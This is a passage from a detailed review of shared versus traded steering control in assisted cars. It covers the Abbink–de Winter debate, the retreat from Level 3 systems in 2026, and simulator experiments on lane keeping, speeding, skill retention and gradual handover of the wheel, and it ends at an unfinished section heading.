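Shared control also adds conflicts between driver and system over the wheel, which traded control mostly avoids. De Winter considers some of them inevitable, because software that predicts what the driver wants will sometimes be wrong. A driver who finds these conflicts irritating enough will switch the system off and lose all its benefits. As for the horse, de Winter points out that riding takes considerable skill and may be the most dangerous recreational activity.

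The two also disagree about which failures matter. Abbink cites an experiment in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who shared control stayed on the road, while drivers who had been supervising did not. De Winter replies that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is rare, and that investigators examine serious crashes so that engineers can fix the causes. From an experiment on emergency steering, he estimates that even if automation crashed in a quarter of emergencies, it would still cause fewer collisions than shared control. But the estimate covers only real emergencies, so it leaves out any crashes the automation might cause by swerving when there was no danger, and the long stretches of ordinary driving in which a supervisor's attention can drift.

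### Does emergency braking count as evidence?

De Winter's best example of successful traded control is automatic emergency braking. Abbink wants to exclude it, along with automatic emergency steering, because these systems protect the driver only in specific cases that are beyond human ability. De Winter accuses him of the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, defending a general claim by redefining its terms to exclude counterexamples. He compares this to critics dismissing chess computers as mere calculation after one had beaten the world champion.

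De Winter is right that emergency braking is traded control, and its success contradicts Abbink's sweeping statement that designers should avoid trading.

But the dispute is mainly about handovers from the car to the driver, and emergency braking passes control from the driver to the car. The driver has been driving all along and does not have to take over from the automation at short notice. The success of emergency braking is therefore little evidence of whether someone who has been supervising can take over in time. Carmakers can also fit emergency braking to a car with shared steering, so it is no reason to choose traded steering.

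In the experiment that de Winter cites, however, drivers did share the steering with the automation during emergencies. Designers can choose between sharing and trading control for emergency steering, so Abbink has no good reason to leave it out.

### Petermeijer's hypothesis

Petermeijer thinks Abbink and de Winter reach different conclusions because they imagine different roads. De Winter assumes that automation can cope with most environments or soon will. Abbink assumes that it will struggle with moderately complex ones for the foreseeable future. Petermeijer proposes that the best scheme depends on how complex the environment is:

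| Environment | Best scheme | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, such as a motorway | Traded control | The automation drives more accurately than a person, who may become drowsy, and it can warn the driver early. |
| Moderately complex | Shared control | The automation makes errors without much warning, and the driver can correct them as they happen. |
| Very complex, such as a city centre with mixed traffic | Manual control | Even shared automation makes too many errors, so the driver has to disengage it. |

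Complex surroundings make handovers riskier because the car may not be able to give the driver enough warning. Drivers rarely make mistakes when they have plenty of time to take over, but often do when they have little. Mercedes's first Level 3 system ran only on particular stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h, which allowed it to give 10 seconds' notice. In a city, the amount of notice a car can give is often unpredictable. Petermeijer therefore recommends that cars in cities use either shared control or traded control with the driver's hands always near the wheel.

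Emergency braking fits the hypothesis too. The situation just before a collision is simple, because it is fairly easy to tell that a crash is coming and that the car should brake hard.

Petermeijer draws the hypothesis as three curves of performance against complexity, which he says are hypothetical. He expects the traded-control curve to extend to more complex environments as technology improves. But he mentions the "lumberjack" hypothesis, which holds that the better automation works in routine conditions, the worse the consequences when it fails. Better automation may therefore make failures rarer but harder for the driver to handle.

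The hypothesis is sensible but hard to test as it stands, because complexity has no agreed unit. If researchers call a road complex whenever the automation fails on it, the prediction can't be wrong. Warning time is easier to study because experimenters can set it to a specific number of seconds.

### Driverless and Level 3 cars in late 2026

In 2022, Abbink wrote that driverless cars operated in the less congested parts of some major cities, but that cars able to drive themselves everywhere were still a long way off. De Winter expected that more cars would soon drive and change lanes on motorways without any input from the driver.

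Driverless taxis have since spread quickly. Alphabet's Waymo operates in 15 US cities and gave 15 million rides in 2025 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). According to state data, it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

European carmakers, by contrast, have been moving away from Level 3. Mercedes dropped its system, Drive Pilot, from the new S-Class launched in January 2026. The system worked only in congested motorway traffic, on roads mapped in detail, in daylight and good weather, according to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site 快科技. German buyers had paid €5,000 to €9,000 for Drive Pilot. Mercedes now plans to go straight to Level 4 cars, which drive themselves under limited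 conditions without needing the driver as a fallback. It doesn't expect to mass-produce them until after 2030.

BMW has left Level 3 out of its updated 7 Series because of weak demand but is still developing the technology, according to *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026). Stellantis, which owns Peugeot and Fiat, has shelved its own Level 3 project, according to an earlier report from the Chinese site 快科技, *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026).

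Waymo's growth counts against Abbink's expectation of slow progress. The far end of Petermeijer's diagram, where city centres are too difficult even for shared control, also no longer describes the best automation. But Waymo's taxis do not rely on passengers to take over, so their success is not evidence that drivers can do so safely. Waymo also still serves only particular areas, so Abbink's point about driving everywhere still holds.

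The retreat from Level 3 is evidence against de Winter's expectation that traded control would keep expanding, at least in the form where drivers may read until the car signals them to take over. According to the reports, the reasons were high costs, narrow operating conditions and infrequent use, so the retreat doesn't show that the handovers were dangerous.

Still, the retreat strengthens Abbink's case in one respect. Mercedes accepted full responsibility for accidents while Drive Pilot was active, which met his condition for trading control. Its replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, works on city streets as well as motorways, but the driver has to watch the road and is again responsible for accidents. By Abbink's reasoning, the driver and the car should now share the steering. Mercedes seems to have moved some way towards this. King (2026) reports in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted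 Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* that the system lets drivers nudge the car through difficult situations.

### Predictions that experiments can check

Petermeijer recommends using identical automation for sharing and trading, so that a comparison doesn't simply reward the better software. He also wants tests in complex environments where the automation reaches its limits. The debate leads to several predictions for such tests:

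- After a silent failure, drivers who share control should correct the car sooner than drivers who were supervising (Abbink).
- When the automation steers correctly in an emergency, sharing control should lead to more collisions than letting the automation steer alone (de Winter).
- Drivers should sometimes be unsure whether shared steering is on, especially when they and the motor agree (de Winter).
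- Conflicts over the wheel should annoy drivers and lead some of them to switch the system off (de Winter).
- After months of use, drivers who share control should still be watching the road and should have kept more of their skill than drivers who supervise (Abbink).
- Sharing should do better when warnings are short, and trading when they are long (Petermeijer).

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested shared and traded steering with the same simple automation. Their 24 participants overtook other vehicles in a simulator, and in every automated trial the car silently steered towards a motorcyclist. Drivers felt less understood by the car the more their steering torque conflicted with the motor's, which fits de Winter's prediction about annoyance. But each trial lasted less than two minutes, and the researchers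 had told participants that the automation might cause a collision. Nobody had time to grow complacent, so the experiment could not test whether sharing control keeps drivers attentive over months.

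## Simulator experiments on ordinary driving

Most experiments on haptic shared control use a driving simulator to compare steering with working guidance against steering manually. They can't show whether sharing control is better than trading it, and de Winter and colleagues found only a few studies that tested the two side by side. But the comparisons with manual steering do measure the small everyday benefits that Abbink counts on to keep drivers using the system. They also reveal side effects that appear even when the automation works properly.

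### Better lane following, more obstacles hit

Griffiths and Gillespie tested their weak, spring-like motor on 11 drivers aged 20 to 63. Each made six five-minute drives along a winding road at 24 km/h, three with the guidance and three without. They had to follow the centre line as closely as possible and steer round 30 obstacles on it, which the automation could not detect.

In one pair of drives, the drivers had nothing else to do. In another, the screen stayed blank unless the driver pressed a key to see the road for one second. In the third, drivers also had to identify which of three loudspeakers had just played a tone.

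| | Change in error with guidance | Obstacles hit without guidance | Obstacles hit with guidance | Other effect of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving only | −30% | 0.57% | 2.8% | |
| Blank screen between glimpses | −41% | 1.8% | 6.4% | 29% fewer glimpses |
| Locating tones | −38% | 3.4% | 4.3%* | Responses 18 milliseconds faster |

*This increase could easily be chance.

Each condition had 330 obstacles, so guidance raised the number of hits from about two to nine in plain driving, and from about six to 21 with the blank screen. The motor always pulled the car towards the line where the obstacles stood, so the car would have hit every one if drivers had let go.

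Griffiths and Gillespie excluded the three seconds around each obstacle from their measure of lane following, so the improvement of 30 per cent or more comes from stretches where the guidance was right. The extra collisions with obstacles happened where the guidance was wrong. They can't be fully explained by drivers looking at the road less often, because collisions also increased when drivers could see the road all the time.

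The faster responses to tones are a very small benefit. In the 18 milliseconds saved, a car at 50 km/h travels 25 centimetres. Guidance sped up responses only between obstacles, not near them, where drivers had to overrule the motor.

### How much the driver adds

Abbink's claim that driver and automation do better together rests partly on an experiment that Mulder, Abbink and Boer published in 2012. On a road with mild bends, drivers who shared the wheel with the automation stayed closer to the lane centre than drivers who steered manually. They also did better than the same guidance with nobody holding the wheel. De Winter points out that the results included a much stronger version of the guidance, which drivers could hardly have overruled. That version steered better by itself than people did.

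The three debaters later ran an experiment together that helps explain both results. They had 32 people drive on an empty single-lane road, with the speed fixed at 100 km/h. The computer predicted where the car would be one second later if the wheel stayed still, and worked out a torque from the predicted errors:

torque = 2 × (0.08 × distance from lane centre + 0.9 × heading error)

The torque is in newton-metres, the distance in metres and the heading error in degrees. A stronger version replaced the 2 with a 4.

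Drivers steering manually averaged 23 cm from the lane centre. With the normal guidance they averaged 16 cm. That guidance alone would have averaged 29 cm, so the two together did better than either alone. With the strong guidance, drivers averaged 14 cm and the guidance alone would have averaged 16 cm, so the drivers' contribution shrank to about 2 cm.

So the advantage of shared steering depends on keeping the motor fairly weak. Results on an empty road, with a computer that always has the lane's exact position, support de Winter's view that accuracy alone is no reason to include the driver.

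### Guiding all the time or only near the edge

Drivers tend to correct the steering when they get too close to the edge of the lane, rather than trying to stay exactly in the middle. The same experiment therefore included two versions of the guidance that did not push on the wheel near the centre. Both started pushing when the predicted error reached half a metre. One stopped as soon as the error fell below that, and the other continued until the car was within 10 cm of the centre.

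Each person drove for just over seven minutes with each version. Near the end of every drive, the researchers switched off the guidance without warning, just before a bend.

| | Manual | Edge only, stops at 50 cm | Edge only, stops at 10 cm | Continuous | Continuous, double strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from lane centre | 23 cm | 21 cm | 19 cm | 16 cm | 14 cm |
| Largest distance from lane centre | 77 cm | 60 cm | 55 cm | 59 cm | 55 cm |
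| Driver's average torque | 0.64 Nm | 0.67 Nm | 0.74 Nm | 0.85 Nm | 0.93 Nm |
| Self-reported workload (0 to 100) | 35 | 33 | 30 | 28 | 24 |
| Satisfaction (−2 to +2) | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Largest distance in an earlier, identical bend | 44 cm | 42 cm | 37 cm | 34 cm | 27 cm |
| Largest distance in the bend after switch-off | 46 cm | 46 cm | 48 cm | 56 cm | 68 cm |

Guidance near the edge prevents large errors about as well as continuous guidance. Continuous guidance keeps the car closer to the centre, and drivers preferred it to the version that stopped at 50 cm, which some found annoying and hard to interpret.

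Drivers reported less work as the guidance got stronger, but their average torque on the wheel went up. This average combined different reactions to double-strength guidance, with some drivers resisting the motor and others almost letting go of the wheel. Several complained that it left them little to do. Drivers also had to press a button when a red square appeared, and their responses showed no clear reduction in mental load. They responded slightly more slowly with the first edge-only version than with continuous guidance, but neither differed reliably from manual driving.

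### What happens when the guidance stops

The last row of the table shows an after-effect, in which drivers keep compensating for a force that is no longer there. Drivers who had the strong guidance strayed 68 cm from the centre after it stopped, compared with 46 cm for manual driving. The smaller increase after normal guidance could be chance. The edge-only versions had no detectable after-effect. The first of them had applied force for only about 3 per cent of the drive, so most drivers could not have noticed that it had stopped.

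With continuous guidance, drivers who had been pushing harder on the wheel before the switch-off tended to move further towards the inside of the bend in the three seconds after it (correlations of 0.58 for normal guidance and 0.54 for strong). They had been resisting the motor, and when it stopped, nothing opposed their push. This is a mild version of the swerve in the parked-van scene.

Losing strong guidance seems to have made drivers temporarily worse than if they had never had it. After the guidance stopped, the time left before the car would cross the edge of the lane fell as low as 3.7 seconds, compared with 5.2 seconds in the same bend during manual driving. The researchers argued that these brief after-effects were less dangerous than driving without guidance, because the minimum during manual driving was 2.4 seconds. But that minimum covers six and a half minutes, while the 3.7-second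 minimum covers about 14 seconds, and a longer period is more likely to include a low value.

### Using the help to drive faster

Griffiths and Gillespie's experiment and the one with 32 drivers both fixed the car's speed, so nobody could respond to the guidance by speeding up. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) let 24 drivers choose their own speed. The road was unusually demanding, because cones marked out a lane 2.2 metres wide, which left 20 cm on each side of the 1.8-metre-wide car. The researchers asked people to drive as they normally would and hit as few cones as possible.

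The continuous guidance used the same formula as before, but with a look-ahead time of 0.7 seconds. The researchers also designed two possible remedies for speeding. One gave full guidance up to 125 km/h, then reduced it steadily to zero at 130 km/h. The other gave guidance only when the car was about to get too close to the cones.

| | Manual | Continuous | Continuous, fading from 125 km/h | Edge only |
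|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average speed | 105.7 km/h | 113.3 km/h | 106.4 km/h | 108.3 km/h |
| Time spent above 125 km/h | 10% | 24% | 5% | 13% |
| Time spent outside the cones | 7.2% | 3.4% | 3.3% | 3.9% |
| Self-reported workload (0 to 100) | 48 | 33 | 33 | 42 |

This is the kind of behavioural adaptation that followed the introduction of radar on ships. An increase from 105.7 to 113.3 km/h gives the car about 15 per cent more energy in a crash and leaves the driver less time to respond. Drivers still kept part of the benefit, though, because they spent less than half as much time outside the cones as when steering manually.

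An earlier experiment by other researchers found no effect on speed. It compared two separate groups, and Melman and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the statistical power to detect a difference. In their own experiment, every driver tried every version.

The fading guidance removed almost all of the speed increase, even though 14 of the 24 drivers never went above 125 km/h with it, and for them it was identical to ordinary continuous guidance. In a practice drive, the researchers had made sure that every driver felt the guidance disappear at high speed. Melman and colleagues infer that expecting to lose the help was enough to discourage speeding.

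In practice, fading has an obvious drawback: someone who speeds anyway gets the least help when a steering error would do the most damage.

The drive ended with a sharp bend that the car could not take at more than about 125 km/h. Average lane keeping in the bend did not differ significantly between the versions. But the two largest errors, of 1.4 and 0.6 metres, came from people using continuous guidance, one of whom had entered the bend at 135 km/h. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they illustrate how extra speed could lead to a crash.

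Melman and colleagues chose a narrow lane, and showed a red dot whenever the car hit a cone, so that drivers would notice how much the guidance helped and any tendency to speed would show up quickly. The 7.6 km/h increase therefore does not predict how much drivers would speed up on ordinary roads.

### The haptic gas pedal

Abbink's laboratory also developed shared control for the accelerator. The haptic gas pedal uses the same information as adaptive cruise control, but pushes back against the driver's foot instead of controlling the speed itself. If the driver keeps pressing with a constant force, the pedal rises as the gap to the car ahead closes, which slows the car. Unlike a steering motor, a pedal that only pushes back can never drive the car on its own, because it can only make accelerating harder.

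In *Design of a Haptic Gas Pedal for Active Car-Following Support*, Mulder, Abbink and colleagues identified three design choices: how to measure the separation between the cars, what kind of feedback to give, and how to relate the two. Two common measures of separation are time headway, which is the gap divided by the following car's speed, and time to contact, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 30 metres behind another, has a headway of 1.5 seconds. If the car in front is going 5 metres per second slower, the time to contact is 6 seconds.

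The pedal can either add a force, which the driver feels immediately, or become stiffer, which the driver notices mainly when pressing further. The best design in the simulator tests changed the stiffness according to time to contact, scaled by headway. Drivers moved the pedal less and kept a slightly steadier gap.

The evidence for the steadier gap is mixed, however. In the debate, de Winter and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Mulder from 2008 as an example of improved car-following, but in the figures they give, the gap varied more with the haptic pedal. The standard deviation of headway was 0.23 with the pedal and 0.20 without it. They give these figures in metres, although headway is a time, so they may have copied the result incorrectly.

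Their other example, from de Winter, Mulder and van Paassen, isn't favourable either. The standard deviation was 0.49 to 0.55 seconds with the haptic pedal and 0.48 seconds without it. That paper describes the benefit found in previous work more cautiously, saying that drivers followed the car in front equally precisely but moved the accelerator less. Measurements of muscle activity suggested that drivers responded partly through spinal reflexes. It is therefore safer to claim that the pedal reduces effort for about the same precision than that it improves car-following.

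### Disagreeing about a bend or a lane change

Haptic guidance can annoy a driver even when the driver and the system are both steering safely. Most systems aim for the lane centre, but few drivers follow it through a bend. Some cut the inside, for example, and the motor pushes them back towards the centre.

Ghys's master's thesis, *Driver's acceptance of trajectory type in trajectory-driven Haptic Shared Control* (2020), compared guidance along four paths: the lane centre, the driver's own usual path, the average path of people with a similar style, and the average path of people with a different style. The driver's own path consistently produced less conflict. Some drivers adapted to the guidance, and for them the average path for their style also worked well. Drivers did not simply prefer the most efficient path, so designers can't assume that everyone will like the best calculated line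 through a bend.

The timing of the guidance also matters. A system that responds only to errors gives no help until the driver has strayed, and drivers can experience its corrections as punishment. Newer designs also help turn the wheel as a bend begins. Ghys tested this early help at 0.5 and 0.92 of the torque needed to follow the path. The stronger setting reduced conflict by up to 87 per cent, and drivers rated it higher.

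But at a setting of 1, the car would follow its path without the driver unless something disturbed it. Reducing conflict this way also leaves the driver less to do, which weakens one of the main reasons for sharing control.

Another option is to change the level of haptic authority, the stiffness around the automation's preferred wheel angle. In another master's thesis, *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control*, Zwaan (2018) kept the wheel easy to move while the car was well within its lane, and increased the stiffness to as much as three times its normal value when the car was less than about two seconds from crossing the lane edge. The 14 drivers fought this system less than one that was always stiff and reported a lower workload, and they kept to the lane about as well. It made no difference whether the wheel stiffened in both directions or only towards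 the nearer edge.

Changing lanes creates a larger disagreement. Suppose a driver using the continuous guidance from the speed experiment moves 3.5 metres into the next lane and straightens up. If the computer is still steering toward the old lane, the formula gives a torque of 2 × 0.08 × 3.5, or 0.56 Nm, pulling the car back. The driver would have to resist this torque, nearly three times the experiment's average guidance torque of 0.21 Nm, for as long as they stayed in the new lane.

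Zwaan's system would make deliberate lane changes harder, because the wheel would stiffen as the car neared the line the driver was trying to cross. De Winter describes the opposite conflict, in which the car would overtake but the driver wants to stay behind.

One way to limit how long the driver has to steer against the motor is to move the system's target to the next lane once the driver has overpowered it, as the lane-keeping system by Nishimura and colleagues does. The driver still has to resist the motor briefly, but not afterwards.

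### Learning to steer with help

De Winter's worry about lost skill draws on the guidance hypothesis in motor learning, which predicts that people who practise with constant physical guidance will come to depend on it and do worse without it than their practice would suggest. Drivers might not learn how far the car turns for a given movement of the wheel, because the motor has been making some of the corrections. Helping only when needed might avoid this. In an earlier experiment that de Winter worked on, some drivers practised with a seat that vibrated when they strayed more than half a metre from the lane centre. They later did better without the vibration than drivers who had never had it.

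Shen and colleagues tested the effect of gradually withdrawing steering help. They taught 48 people to drive a simulated racing circuit while the computer controlled the speed. Everyone did eight laps without help, 25 training laps and, after a ten-minute break, eight more without help. One group trained with no help and another with full help throughout. For the third, the help started at full strength and decreased according to the driver's score on each lap, reaching zero by the last two training laps. The score, out of 100, combined lap time, staying on the track and finishing the lap.

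| Training | Score before | Score after | Average time for completed laps after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5 | 68.0 | 112.2 s |
| Full help | 39.2 | 63.4 | 111.9 s |
| Help that decreased | 49.6 | 86.8 | 108.8 s |

People who trained with full guidance scored about 95 by the end of training but only 63 once the guidance was removed, as the guidance hypothesis predicts. A high score with guidance can therefore be a poor sign of what the driver has learned.

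However, full help in this experiment was hardly shared control. At the highest setting, the motor was designed to cancel any torque the driver applied, so drivers held a wheel that the computer turned. They still improved about as much as those who had taught themselves. The result therefore doesn't show that guidance drivers can overrule would hold them back as much.

The third group did much better, and all its members finished every test lap. Its starting score was higher, possibly by chance, and it also gained more points than the other groups. But the researchers had told this group how to work with the system at each stage, for example when to intervene cautiously and when to take the lead, so some of the improvement may have come from that advice.

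Learning to race is also different from keeping an everyday skill. Testing people after a ten-minute break shows whether they remember what they have just practised, but it doesn't show how a year of shared steering affects an experienced driver. In the experiment with 32 drivers, each person spent only 37 minutes at the wheel.

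## Experiments comparing gradual and instant handover

Shared control can also be used during the transition from automatic to manual driving. A car can reduce its steering motor's torque over a few seconds while the driver takes hold of the wheel, instead of switching the motor off instantly. Some of de Winter's objections to constant sharing are weaker here because the sharing soon ends.

There is good mechanical reason to expect a gradual release to help. Wada (2020) explains in *Haptic shared control と その自動運転への応用* that drivers who are in position and ready to drive can still steer badly for a moment, because they need time to get used to how the car responds. If they take over by pushing against the motor, its resistance also vanishes while they are still pushing, as in the parked-van scene. Sonoda, Wada and Okada (2021) describe another problem in *Transferring From Automated to Manual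 Driving When Traversing a Curve*. In a bend, the motor's torque balances the tyres' tendency to straighten the wheel, so when the motor cuts out, the wheel springs back towards the centre even if the driver has done nothing wrong.

### Three ways to release the wheel

#### A fixed ramp

The simplest design reduces the motor's torque at a fixed rate. Suppose a car is going round a gentle motorway bend at 100 km/h, and holding the wheel at the right angle takes 2 Nm. If the motor's torque falls by 0.5 Nm every second, the driver must supply 0.5 Nm after one second, 1 Nm after two seconds and the full 2 Nm after four seconds, when the motor's torque reaches zero.

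Now suppose the driver's hands are on the wheel, but they are still working out what is happening and add no torque. They feel the wheel turn slowly back towards the centre, and the car drifts towards the outside of the bend. If the bend requires a sideways acceleration a, and the steering angle falls in step with the torque, then t seconds into a ramp lasting T seconds:

drift = a t³ / (6T)

The table gives rough figures for an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared. The car is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane.

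| How the motor releases the wheel | Drift after 1 second | Drift after 2 seconds | Time until the car starts to leave the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.50 m | 2.00 m | 1.3 s |
| Over 0.8 seconds (2.5 Nm per second) | 0.21 m | 1.31 m | 1.7 s |
| Over 4 seconds (0.5 Nm per second) | 0.04 m | 0.33 m | 2.7 s |

The slow ramp gives this driver 1.4 seconds more than an instant switch-off, but it continues to the end whether or not the driver has started steering. It also hinders a driver who responds quickly and wants to leave the motor's path, perhaps to avoid debris, because the motor still applies three quarters of its original torque one second into the ramp.

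Besides a linear ramp, Shehmar and colleagues describe an S-shaped ramp, which starts and ends gently, and an exponential one, which transfers authority quickly at first and then more slowly.

#### A ramp that depends on the driver's steering

Wada, who also worked on the lane-keeping system by Nishimura and colleagues, helped to develop a ramp that responds to the driver:

1. The car issues a takeover request and keeps steering.
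2. The driver presses a button to accept, or a set time passes. The motor then weakens enough for the driver to steer along with it.
3. When the system detects from the steering that the driver means to take over, it weakens the motor further in response to what the driver does.
4. When the motor's strength reaches zero, the driver has full control.

This ramp can wait for a driver who is slow to start steering, but the system has to treat steering as a sign of readiness. Maggi (2022), in *Safe and Seamless Transfer of Control Authority*, objects that drivers who push against the automation may do so unintentionally or without understanding the traffic. A button press helps show that the driver wants control, but not that they know what to do once they have it.

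#### Guiding first, then releasing

In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface*, Lv, Li and colleagues (2020) tried to measure readiness more directly. Their system uses a camera to judge whether the driver is paying attention and estimates how stiff the driver's arms are. It then rates the driver's ability as low, medium or high, and sets the maximum share of the steering the driver can have at 30, 60 or at least 90 per cent respectively.

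In the first phase, the motor applies torque to prompt the driver to steer the right way. The second phase begins when the driver supplies 60 per cent of the torque the car needs to follow its planned path. The motor then supplies only the difference between the driver's torque and their permitted share. Once the driver has supplied at least 90 per cent for 1.5 seconds, the system switches off.

Throughout both phases, the automation adds whatever torque is still missing directly to the car's steering, so the driver doesn't feel it at the wheel. For example, if a bend needs 1 Nm and the driver, with a limit of 90 per cent, supplies 0.7 Nm, the motor adds 0.2 Nm at the wheel and the automation adds the last 0.1 Nm.

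The total torque therefore always equals what the automation has calculated. This protects a driver who steers too little, but it could be dangerous if the driver has seen something the automation has missed. If that driver pushed with 3 Nm to swerve further into the bend, the motor would, according to the equations, push back with 2.1 Nm. The car would keep to its planned path until the system released control.

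### Is the steering steadier?

Saito, Wada and Sonoda (2018), in *Control Authority Transfer Method for Automated-to-Manual Driving Via a Shared Authority Mode*, tested the steering-dependent ramp in a simulator. Drivers had to watch the road during automated driving and took over near a motorway exit. The ramp significantly reduced instability in the steering wheel's turning speed. Sonoda and colleagues then tested gradual transfer in a bend and found that both the steering and the car's motion were more stable than in a handover without shared control.

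How much a ramp seems to help depends on when the instant handover takes place. In 2019, Kondo, Wada and Sonoda tested a ramp in which the motor weakened steadily after the driver began to steer. According to van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, the car held its lane position more steadily with the ramp than when the automation switched off at the takeover request, but there was no significant difference when the automation switched off only after the driver intervened. The first comparison favours the ramp because an immediate switch-off leaves nobody steering until the driver responds. The drivers had also been blindfolded, which, as Maggi points out, is unlike a normal automated journey.

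Van Dintel's own experiment, for a master's thesis that Abbink and Petermeijer supervised, used the fairer comparison. Thirty drivers played *Angry Birds* on a touch screen while a simulated car drove along a three-lane motorway at 100 km/h. From time to time, a stationary vehicle appeared ahead and the car issued a takeover request with a time budget of 5 or 7 seconds. The drivers had to change lanes to pass the stationary vehicle.

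Each driver did this ten times with each method. In the instant handover, pressing the brake or turning the wheel with more than 2 Nm switched the automation off. In the shared handover, the same action weakened the motor's guidance, which still helped with the lane change and stayed on until the driver pressed a button. The shared handover was therefore a step down to shared control rather than a continuous reduction of guidance to zero.

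With the shared handover, the car's path varied less, its peak sideways acceleration was lower, and drivers steered clear of a collision course earlier. These benefits were statistically significant with both time budgets. But variation was measured as the car's departure from each driver's own average path, and the guidance always supported the same four-second lane change. That would tend to make the paths more alike even if the driver had no better control. The lower acceleration and earlier escape from the collision course are more convincing evidence of a benefit.

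Drivers also had four collisions with instant handover and one with shared handover, but these are little help in comparing the two methods. In all five, the driver failed to respond in time, and the methods differed only after the driver had responded.

Lv and colleagues tested their two-phase system in a real car, with 26 drivers on a closed track. While the driver read news on a phone, the car drove at 36 km/h and then issued a takeover request either in a bend or just after signalling a lane change. They compared the system with a ramp that reduced the motor's torque by 2.5 Nm per second.

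| | Simple ramp | Two-phase system |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stable steering in the bend | 8.0 s | 4.4 s |
| Time to stable steering in the lane change | 7.9 s | 4.4 s |
| Driver's average torque in the bend | 0.90 Nm | 0.80 Nm |
| Standard deviation of that torque | 0.21 Nm | 0.07 Nm |

The simple ramp was nearly an instant switch-off, because at 2.5 Nm per second a torque of 0.9 Nm falls to zero in less than 0.4 seconds. The experiment is therefore better evidence of whether guidance helps than of how one gradual ramp compares with another.

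The improvement of 3.5 seconds or more is also partly a result of how it was measured. Lv and colleagues counted steering as stable when the driver had supplied at least 90 per cent of the calculated torque for 1.5 seconds, and they designed their system to bring drivers to exactly that level. A driver who chose a slightly different but safe path could take longer to meet the criterion. The smaller variation between drivers is still encouraging, especially in a real car, but the drivers faced only routine manoeuvres at low speed.

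### Does the driver respond sooner?

A ramp that starts when the driver touches the wheel can't speed up their first response. Van Dintel found no overall difference in reaction time between the methods. With a 5-second time budget, drivers averaged 1.98 seconds with the shared handover and 2.07 seconds with the instant one. With 7 seconds, they averaged 2.69 seconds with the shared handover and 2.55 seconds with the instant one.

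Guidance that starts at the takeover request could in principle show the driver what to do. Morales-Alvarez, Certad and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Driving Systems*, tested this with 23 drivers in a simulator. The car was travelling at 80 km/h when boxes fell onto the road 100 metres ahead, which left about 4.5 seconds to avoid them. In half the trials, a motor gently turned the steering wheel towards a path round the boxes. The drivers had been doing one of three tasks, or no task, beforehand.

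| Task before the request | Drivers who hit the boxes, without and with guidance | Error from an ideal path, without and with guidance | Reaction time, without and with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 and 9* | 3.6 m and 3.0 m* | 0.91 s and 1.00 s* |
| Naming colours shown on a phone | 20 and 6 | 4.8 m and 2.9 m | 1.36 s and 1.09 s |
| Picking screws out of a bag | 18 and 9 | 5.0 m and 3.1 m | 1.23 s and 1.22 s* |
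| Writing a text backwards on a phone | 15 and 4 | 3.2 m and 2.3 m | 1.23 s and 1.37 s* |

*The difference was not statistically significant.

Collisions fell from 68 in 92 trials without guidance to 28 in 92 with it. Reaction time improved significantly after only one of the tasks. That result is doubtful because reaction time was measured as the time until the steering wheel had turned two degrees, and the motor could turn the wheel by itself. Morales-Alvarez and colleagues attribute the drop in collisions to the guidance starting the manoeuvre before the driver did.

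The experiment is therefore better evidence for automatic help in an emergency than for a gradual handover. The car had the locations of the boxes and a path around them. If it could work these out reliably, there would be little reason to make a distracted person steer. Drivers who had no other task gained least, because they started steering sooner and overrode the guidance.

Without guidance, 15 of 23 drivers hit the boxes even when they had no other task, although they began to steer in less than a second on average. Only a few drivers crashed in van Dintel's experiment, which had a similar time budget. Those drivers knew what to expect because they had practiced takeovers and faced the same hazard many times.

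### When guidance gets in the way

In van Dintel's experiment, the guidance made lane changes smoother but left less space between the car and the stationary vehicle. The guidance's fixed four-second lane change explains this well. With a five-second time budget, drivers took about two seconds to respond, which left about three seconds before they reached the vehicle. The guidance was therefore still steering them gradually into the next lane when they drew level with the vehicle.

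Drivers wanted to turn more sharply than the guidance steered them, and their torque conflicted with the motor's far more with the 5-second time budget than with the 7-second one. They also made more steering corrections with the shared handover than with the instant one under the shorter budget, but fewer under the longer one. Van Dintel judges that the guidance did not steer drivers towards a collision, although it left them a smaller safety margin. Still, the motor resisted a correct manoeuvre when the driver had the least time to overcome that resistance. Van Dintel recommends adapting the path to the urgency of the situation and to how the driver begins the lane change.

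Input mixing can cause a similar problem with braking. *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, Tongji University, 2021) compared full handover with a version that gave the driver's and the automation's commands a fixed 50 per cent weight each. The automation copied an experienced driver's recorded steering and pedal use.

The 32 participants followed another car through a simulated town, where traffic moved at 30 to 50 km/h. In ordinary scenarios, the car ahead braked as hard as it could one second after the takeover request. In urgent ones, it braked at the moment of the request.

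Sharing control significantly increased the shortest time to collision in both scenarios, which is a safety benefit. In urgent scenarios, 26 of the 32 drivers gained more than 0.2 seconds. But the total time drivers spent dangerously close to a collision did not fall significantly. Drivers generally braked later when they shared control, perhaps because they expected the automation to help, and several crashed in urgent scenarios.

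One driver did clearly worse with sharing than with full handover. This person braked 0.8 seconds earlier, but the car did not slow down enough. Equal weighting could explain this, because pressing the brake fully would produce only half the normal command if the recorded driver had not been braking at that point in the drive.

Zhou and colleagues attribute poor results with shared control to mental overload and suggest training. This driver reported a workload almost 19 points higher than with full handover, but one person's results can't establish a cause. The poor results could also have raised the workload, since anyone would find driving stressful if the brakes responded only half as much as expected.

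### Who starts the handover

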